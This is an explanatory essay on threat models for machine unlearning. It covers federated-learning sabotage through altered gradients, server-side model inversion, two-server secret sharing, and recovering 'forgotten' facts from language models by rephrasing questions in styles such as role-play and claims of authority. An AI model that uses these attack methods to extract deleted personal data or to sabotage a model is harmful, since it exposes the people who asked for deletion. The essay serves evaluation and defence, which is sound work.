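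For example, suppose H is the identity matrix, so it has no effect, and the target's gradient is (1, 0). Deleting an example with gradient (0.2, 0.9) raises the target's loss by about 0.2. If the attacker alters the example so that its gradient becomes (0.9, 0.2), deleting it raises the loss by about 0.9. The attack is a form of over-unlearning aimed at one person instead of a whole class.

In tests on three datasets, the attack succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time with malicious requests amounting to 0.3 per cent. The paper measures an attacker's power as the share of the attacker's own training data that is altered. If the 0.3 per cent is that share, an attacking hospital with 5,000 scans would need to alter 15 of them.

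Chen, Lin and colleagues call this a black-box attack and assume that the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights of the shared model. This seems inconsistent with their own account of federated learning, in which every client downloads the model before training it and so would know more about it than this attacker does. But the attacker must also know the target's features to imitate them, and a bank may not have that information about a rival's customer.

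In the early rounds, malicious clients sent much larger gradient updates than honest ones, so the proposed defence is for the server to look for unusually large updates and shrink them. But an honest hospital with unusual patients might also send large updates, and shrinking them would weaken the model for those patients. The server also has to see each client's update separately, which some federated systems prevent to protect privacy.

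### The server's view, and splitting the server in two

A federated server usually sees more than any client. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* starts from *FedRecover*, an unlearning method that requires the server to store every client's gradients and every version of the shared model. When a client leaves, the server replays training from the initial model, correcting the remaining clients' stored gradients in each round.

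A server with this archive can attack before anyone leaves, because individual gradients can be used to recover images pixel by pixel and text token by token, according to the same paper. Comparing model versions is more useful to a server that sees only combined updates. In *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, an honest-but-curious server records the model's parameters during unlearning and uses the changes to infer the removed data, which can be single examples, all of a client's data or a whole class.

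Reconstruction is harder in a federated system than with a single hosted model. In *DRAUN*, Lamri, Alam and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks designed for hosted models fail in federated systems, and propose one that works against optimisation-based unlearning methods. They tested it against five such methods, on five datasets and five model architectures, and conclude that current federated unlearning remains vulnerable.

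*Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* proposes a scheme called Starfish, which divides the server's archive between two servers. A client splits each number v in its gradient into two shares. It picks v₁ at random and sets

v₂ = v − v₁

with all arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With 101 as the prime, a client could split 37 into 80 and 58, because 80 + 58 = 138, which is 37 more than 101. Each server gets one share. Either share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so it reveals nothing about the 37.

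The servers can still calculate with the shares. If each adds its share of one hospital's number to its share of another's, the two results are shares of the total. Other operations take more work and require the servers to exchange messages, so Starfish tries to avoid unnecessary ones. It doesn't recalculate every training round. For each round i, it measures how closely the departing client's gradient g_i matched the change in the shared model:

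τ_i = g_i · (M_i − M_{i−1}) / (‖g_i‖ ‖M_i − M_{i−1}‖)

A value near 1 means the client pushed the model in the direction it actually moved. Starfish recalculates only the rounds with the highest values. If the servers recalculate 60 per cent of 100 rounds, they skip the 40 in which the client mattered least by this measure. They also correct accumulated errors from time to time with help from the remaining clients.

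"Certified" refers to a mathematical limit on how far the model after unlearning can be from one retrained without the departing client. The limit depends on assumptions about the training process, and it doesn't restrict what someone could learn by comparing versions of the model. Starfish shares its models unencrypted with all participants, so a hospital that wants to retaliate still receives the old and new weights.

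Starfish depends on the two servers not colluding, because together they could add up their shares and read every stored gradient. The security analysis also assumes both servers follow the procedure. The paper acknowledges that a malicious server could send different models to different clients to tell their updates apart, but leaves that threat to future work. Two organisations with competing interests would be a better choice for the servers than two departments of one company, though the hospitals would still have to trust them not to collude.

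Splitting the archive between two servers also helps a hospital that leaves, because the hospital needs only one of them to be honest about deleting its shares of the hospital's gradients. The other server's shares are then useless, provided that nobody has already copied or combined the shares.

### Downloaded language models

A developer who openly releases a language model gives white-box access to strangers. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) tested existing unlearning methods in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* and found that further training can restore knowledge the methods appeared to remove. They propose a method designed to make this harder. The developer can't control or observe what downloaders do with the model, while the hospital can at least see the queries that clinics send.

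A downloader usually has only one of the two sets of weights that the cloud company has. If the developer unlearns the data before releasing the model, the original weights stay private, and outsiders can't subtract one set from the other. But if the developer released the model first and unlearned the data later, perhaps because somebody found their personal details in it, anyone who kept the earlier release can download the new version and compare the two.

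Researchers also publish unlearned versions of models whose originals are already public. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports on a study of 23 such versions by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic's fellowship programme. On standard multiple-choice tests, the models appeared to have forgotten the specialised subject targeted for unlearning. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. The study concerned knowledge of a whole subject, which may be more deeply embedded in a model than one person's record.

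An unlearned model can reveal what was removed even to someone who doesn't have the original. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) tries to recover the questions an operator wanted a model to stop answering. Suppressing the answers can change the model's behaviour around them in a recognisable way. If a model refuses to discuss one patient's illness but invents an answer for any name it has never seen, the refusal suggests that the patient asked for deletion. NPO, one of the unlearning methods in the study, suppressed the answers well, but the attack still reconstructed a large share of the questions. The attack relies on patterns in the questions that the model still answers. It was less reliable at working out how many people the operator had removed.

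### Recovering facts by asking for them

Someone who only questions a model may also recover the supposedly forgotten facts. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which Microsoft Research publicised in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that the researchers had recovered forgotten facts "in up to 84.3% of tests".

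Gupta and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods leave the weights alone and change only what the model reads before it answers. These two did worse as the number of authors to forget grew, so the researchers tested only the other four with difficult questions.

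The test covered 40 questions about two of the invented authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles, such as role-play, claims of authority and multiple choice, and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The success rate against the model without any unlearning was 87.5 per cent.

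| Unlearning method | Forget quality (1 is best) | Average success rate | Range across the eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |

Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model's behaviour on the deleted data resembles that of a model never trained on it. SimNPO had an almost perfect score, yet about three quarters of its responses counted as successes. The 84.3 per cent in the press report is for RMU, which had the lowest forget quality of the four.

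The success rates probably overstate how many facts the questions recovered. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. Of the other three, one revealed the fact but scored 0.190 and counted as a failure, and two were wrong but counted as successes. In one of the wrong responses, the model said an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the response 0.739.

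Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by showing that its scores correlate strongly (0.924) with the overlap in wording between each response and the correct answer. But a wrong answer can share many words with the correct one. The wrong answer about the parents contains 11 of the correct answer's 14 words in the same order, but lacks the three that matter. Repeated attempts could add more false alarms. If the judge wrongly passed one in five incorrect answers and the attacker could try five times, about two thirds of the questions would count as successes without the model revealing anything.

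The paper gives no success rate for a model that never learned about the authors, which would show how often a model can guess the facts correctly. If that rate were 20 per cent, the results would be strong evidence that the facts survived unlearning, but if it were 70 per cent, most of the apparent recovery could be guesswork. The study does contain some clear recoveries. When asked for one author's birthplace, the SimNPO model gave the correct city and country, and another model reproduced a long description of an author's style word for word.

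When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages without trying to manipulate the model, only 33 of 1,116 responses counted as leaks. That test measured overlap in wording instead of using the judge, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The study also covers only one small model and only invented people.

None of these questions requires access to the weights, so a customer of a hosted model could ask them too. But a downloader can ask as many as they like without anyone noticing.

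### Replacing a fact instead of removing it

Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, report much better resistance to questioning with a different approach. Whiteout trains a model on about ten examples that give a plausible false value for a person's birthday, email address or home address. This teaches the model to associate the person with the false value, rather than trying to make it forget the real one.

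Unlearning that protects a fact against ordinary questions can fail against a downloader, who can read the model's probabilities. To withstand a downloader, it has to make the true value no more likely than any wrong answer. Suppose a model gives a false birthday a probability of 0.99 and the true one 0.005, with the other 363 days of an ordinary year sharing the remaining 0.005. Someone who asks for the birthday will almost always get the false date, but a downloader will see that the true date is 363 times as likely as the average date among the rest.

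Ha and colleagues tested Whiteout on six open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Some of their attackers could read and change the weights, knew how Whiteout worked, or already knew part of the answer, such as the year of birth. The paper reports that none of the attacks, including further training and storing the weights less precisely, broke the protection, and that the models remained about as useful as before.

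These results don't show that Whiteout would have done better than the four methods in Gupta and colleagues' test, because the two studies used different facts, models, attacks and measures of success. Whiteout also has a narrower aim. The patient wants a model like the one the hospital would have trained without her scan, and changing one fact about her wouldn't achieve that.

Whiteout requires the developer to know the true value to protect it, and it makes the model state something false about a real person. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same technique to plant misinformation, so a developer would have to verify each request. They also assume that the information is no longer on the internet, and they exclude attackers who could work out an address by asking about a neighbour. If the developer released the model before applying Whiteout, anyone who kept the earlier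 version can still ask it for the birthday.

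## Is a server with white-box access the most plausible attacker?

A hospital can't prepare equally for the clinic clerk, the saboteur, the downloader and its own cloud company, so it helps to know which of them is most likely to attack. No published study appears to rank them. But the assumptions behind the published attacks suggest an argument for putting the server first:

1. Attacks on unlearned models work best with the weights, especially those from both before and after the deletion.
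2. Servers have these weights in the normal course of their work.
3. Ordinary participants don't have them.
4. The server can learn something from the attack that it doesn't already know.

If all four claims are true, the party best equipped to attack also has a reason to. Counting real incidents would be a better test, but the attacks in these studies are experiments on models that researchers trained or downloaded themselves, so they don't show how often anyone attacks a working service.

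### What the weights add

Anyone with a model's weights can compute its output for any input, so an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker with only the outputs of the same model versions can do, and often much more. In Hu and colleagues' inversion study, the curious host recovered images of deleted data, while the user could learn only the data's class.

Xuan and Li (2025), in *Verifying Robust Unlearning*, use the weights differently. Their attacker has both versions of the model and a deleted image x. He looks for a small change δ to the image that makes the unlearned model f_u answer as the original model f did:

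minimise ‖f_u(x + δ) − f(x)‖

An attacker with white-box access can use the unlearned model's gradients to work out how to adjust each pixel of an image. On TinyImageNet, an unlearning method called SalUn left the model unable to recognise any images of a deleted class. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, the model recognised 60 per cent of them. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 6 per cent. Models retrained without the class recognised none of the altered images on either dataset, which suggests that SalUn had not removed all information about the class.

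This attack doesn't reveal the image, because the attacker must already have it. It works better as a test of unlearning than as a way to steal data. Deleting a whole class also makes the comparison with retraining unusually clear, since a model retrained without that class has no examples that would lead it to predict the class. If only one patient's data is deleted, a retrained model will still have learned to recognize her disease from other patients' scans.

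An attacker can learn more from two versions of a model than from the weights of one. Suppose the hospital fully retrains its model without the departed patient's scan, then moves it to a second cloud company that never receives the old version. That company can read every weight but can't learn anything about the scan from them, because the new weights don't depend on it. The clerk can't read any weights, but if he saved the old model's answer, he can see how far her probability of disease fell.

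Sabotage needs much less access, because the server changes the weights for the attacker. In Hu and colleagues' study of over-unlearning, a user who could see only the model's outputs made it fail on most photographs of airplanes. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), the attacker wants to erase a language model's knowledge of a person or other entity but has no right to request this. He instead requests the removal of entities he does have a right to remove, choosing ones whose representations in the model overlap with the target's.

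This attacker can look for the overlaps directly if the developer has released the weights, and otherwise he can estimate them with another model from the same family. The weights help him choose his requests, but he can't damage the model without making those requests, and he needs enough eligible entities to choose from. There is therefore good evidence that having the weights makes attacks that recover data stronger, but we can't infer much from it about who is likely to sabotage a model.

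### Who can reach both versions

Researchers disagree about whether even the server keeps both versions of the model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* assumes it does, but *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* assumes the new model immediately overwrites the old one, so attackers "can rarely obtain dual model snapshots".

In Hu and colleagues' attack, the host replaces the old version of the model with the new one, so it has access to both. The search for the deleted image repeatedly calculates gradients with the original weights, so the host has to keep them until the search ends. If its contract with the hospital requires it to destroy those weights immediately, running the attack breaches the contract, and the host is no longer just honest-but-curious. If the contract allows it to keep them for a few weeks in case the new version fails, it can run the attack in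 that time without breaking the rule on destroying them.

Participants who use a hosted model normally can't read its weights, but federated clients and people who download open models aren't the only exceptions. *SoK* (2022), an overview of how researchers define privacy attacks on machine learning, points out that a company gives its customers white-box access when it puts a model on their devices, and that an attacker who steals a model through queries can also operate as if he had white-box access.

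But a stolen copy is less useful against unlearning. The thief would have to copy the model both before and after unlearning, then subtract one copy's weights from the other's. A copy built from a model's answers can behave like the original without having the same weights, so errors in the two copies could easily hide the effect of removing one patient's data.

Obtaining answers from both versions of the model is much easier, but papers also disagree about whether this access is realistic. *Dual-View Inference Attack* calls it realistic because users need it to confirm that the server has removed their data. *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey* (2024) calls it "sometimes impractical", particularly for users who can't see the weights, and *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* calls it "often unrealistic".

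*Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* objects that requiring the original model for an attack violates the purpose of unlearning, since that model contains the private data. Its own attack uses only the unlearned model and treats that model's outputs as imperfect labels to infer which classes the deleted examples belonged to. But the objection concerns what a server should do with the old model, and an attacker could still have kept something from before the deletion.

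*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* also overstates what the earlier attacks need. It claims that the 2021 attack, which compares a record's probabilities before and after deletion, relies on the old model's weights, but that attack uses only the outputs. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) assumes a user who sees only the current model's answers and can't compare them with earlier ones, but it concedes in a footnote that even someone who can only send queries may be able to make such comparisons.

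The two sides partly describe different attackers, one who saved the old model's answers, like the clerk, and one who arrived too late to do so. *Dual-View Inference Attack* makes the stronger claim that users can often reach both versions, but it supports this with research on verification rather than an example of a working service.

Published threat models cover all the main combinations of access:

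| What the attacker has | Where studies assume it |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the new version | *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*; the black-box attacker in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* |
| Weights of the new version | The downloader in Yan and colleagues' study; the white-box attackers in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* |
| Outputs of both versions | *Dual-View Inference Attack*; *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*; the user in Hu and colleagues' inversion study |
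| Weights of both versions | The host in Hu and colleagues' inversion study; the white-box attacker in Maheri and colleagues' study; Xuan and Li; the "parameter-aware" adversary of Jasiorski and colleagues |

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* says it is unrealistic to assume that an attacker can access the model from both before and after unlearning, yet it gives two of its three attackers all the weights of the unlearned model. Users of a hosted model don't have those weights either. The server is the party most likely to have them, and it probably had the original weights too.

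### What a server could still learn

The claim that a server has something to gain is the weakest part of the argument. A company that trained the model, or a host that receives the scan with the deletion request, does not need inversion because it could secretly keep a copy of the scan against the patient's wishes.

The best reply is that many people can get the weights without ever having had the data, so they couldn't simply have kept a copy of the scan. They include the cloud company that only hosts the model and the engineer who can't open the archive of scans. A thief may also find old weights on a backup server that never held scans. A company that later buys the hospital's diagnostic software might receive several years of model files and no training data.

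It is unclear how common hosts without the training data are. Hu and colleagues cite Lufthansa Technik's use of Google Cloud AutoML as a successful example of machine learning as a service. But AutoML customers upload their training data to Google's cloud, whereas the host in the study never has it.

Outsourcing can also leave the data with someone who no longer runs the model. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, an outside company trains the model and prepares hashes of the training data so the model's owner can reject altered deletion requests. The best-informed attacker in the study is a user who colludes with one of that company's developers. This attacker wants to damage the model, so his advantage comes from knowing the training data, not from reading the weights after the deletion.

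A host that lacks the data also needs a reason to want it. An unlabelled chest scan may be worth little to a cloud company, certainly less than the hospital's business. Knowing that a whole class had been removed could be more valuable. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* warns that traces of unlearning can reveal a company's internal operations to competitors. A cloud company that also sold diagnostic software, for example, might want to know that the hospital had withdrawn all its scans of a particular disease. An individual employee might act out of curiosity alone, and wouldn't have to justify the computing time to a customer.

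### Plausibility, capability and harm

An attacker is capable if it would probably succeed, plausible if it is likely to try with the access it actually has, and harmful if its success would do a lot of damage. A separate host with both sets of weights is the attacker most capable of recovering the content of a deleted scan, but it isn't necessarily the most plausible or the most harmful.

The number of possible attackers affects plausibility. Suppose the hospital has one cloud host, with a 5 per cent chance of attempting inversion in a given year, and 200 clinics, each with a 1 per cent chance of employing someone who compares answers to find out who left. If the clinics act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

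1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

In this hypothetical example, the host is five times as likely to attack as any particular clinic, but the hospital is far more likely to face an attack from some clinic than from its host. The server can therefore be the most plausible individual attacker even when an attack is more likely to come from the participants as a group. Nobody has measured the real probabilities.

The two attacks also cause different kinds of harm. The host might recover a scan without knowing whose it is, since the weights don't include a list of names. The clerk learns much less, perhaps only that a patient withdrew, but he already has her scan and knows who she is. If the training data consists of faces or text containing names, the host can usually identify people too, which makes its attack much worse. People may also be most likely to request deletion of data they consider especially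 sensitive, which is the data that inversion targets.

Sabotage can harm patients who never contributed a scan, because clinics use the model to diagnose them. A server can also pretend to comply with deletion requests and so harm everyone who made one, even if it recovers no data. Xue and colleagues assume a dishonest provider that can manipulate the training data, alter the audit logs and fine-tune the finished model to pass a verification test. This provider is dangerous because it controls the whole process, and much less because it can read the weights.

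A company that trains, unlearns and hosts its own model is probably more likely to fake deletion than to attempt inversion, because faking it saves money and requires no special skill. So the argument that a white-box server is the most plausible attacker holds mainly where one organisation has the old and new weights and a different one has the data.

### What to test in four cases

*SoK* recommends that a threat model ideally match what real attackers can do. An evaluator who isn't sure what that is may prefer to assume more access. If a deleted scan stays private from a strong attacker with both sets of weights, it should also stay private from the clerk, who has less access. But a method that fails against the strong attacker might still protect the scan from the clerk.

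This reasoning works only if the attack used in the test makes good use of its access. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) tests its method with a black-box membership attack on the final model. The attacker knows the general procedure but can't see the weights or the method's stored summaries of identities, and doesn't adapt the attack to the method's internal structure. The server would have both the weights and the summaries, so even if the method passes this test, that wouldn't show that it protects anyone from the server. Giving the same simple attack access to the weights and summaries wouldn't make the test much stronger unless the attack used them.

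Suppose the hospital trains, unlearns and hosts its own model. If the service returns probabilities, an evaluator who wants to know what outsiders can learn should assume they have full probabilities from the model before and after unlearning. This applies even if the old version is now offline, because an outsider may have saved its answers, as the clerk did. The evaluator should also test whether people who can contribute data can sabotage the model through deletion requests, because recovery tests don't detect this.

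An auditor examining the hospital itself should assume that the hospital could have altered the logs and the model it supplied for testing. Testing whether the hospital could reconstruct a scan from the weights is less urgent, since it has had the scan all along, but this test becomes important if employees without access to patient records can open old model files.

If the hospital does the unlearning and uploads only the result to a separate host, the evaluator should give the test attacker both sets of weights. It is safer to also tell the attacker the unlearning method and its settings, as Maheri and colleagues do, because the hospital may have described its method publicly. A privacy guarantee that depends on the host not knowing the method could fail once the host learns it, even if the model hasn't changed.

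If the host unlearns using data that patients upload, a test with altered uploads matters more than the recovery test. Hu and colleagues note that the authorised user who submits the data could be malicious or "could be compromised". An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume an upload is safe just because it comes from an honest patient's account.

A thief who breaches the host gets whatever files the host kept. If the host had already destroyed the old weights, the thief has only the new ones, and the evaluator can test those together with any old answers the thief might have saved as a customer. If the thief stole the old weights before the deletion, the evaluator should test them together with the new version's outputs. None of the threat models in the table above assumes that combination.

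Backups make a breach much worse. If the host updates the model every month and keeps 13 versions, one break-in gives a thief 12 before-and-after pairs, each reflecting one month's deletions. The evaluator should test every pair the host's retention policy allows, especially those from months with few deletions, because small groups are easier to reconstruct. Hu and colleagues' inversion attack would work just as well for a thief with the same two files.

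For an open release, Yan and colleagues assume that a downloader can read the unlearned weights and has a small part of the deleted data, but has no earlier version of the model. The downloader trains the model further on that data to try to restore the rest. This is the right test for a developer who unlearns the data before the first release. If the developer has already released a version trained on the data, the evaluator should assume that the downloader has both sets of weights.

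Some downloaders will replace the earlier version voluntarily. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* suggests that companies building on a released model may have a stronger incentive to update it when the unlearning removes harmful knowledge, because the new version protects their own users. A stranger's request to delete personal data gives them less reason to switch, so old copies are probably more likely to stay in use when the unlearning was done for privacy.

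*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* describes how an attacker can study a model's public weights to decide which removals would do the most damage to knowledge about somebody else. If a developer releases the weights and accepts removal requests, the evaluator should also test for this attack. The test attacker should be able to read the weights and choose from the removals the developer would accept. The evaluator should then measure what the model has lost about people who didn't request removal.
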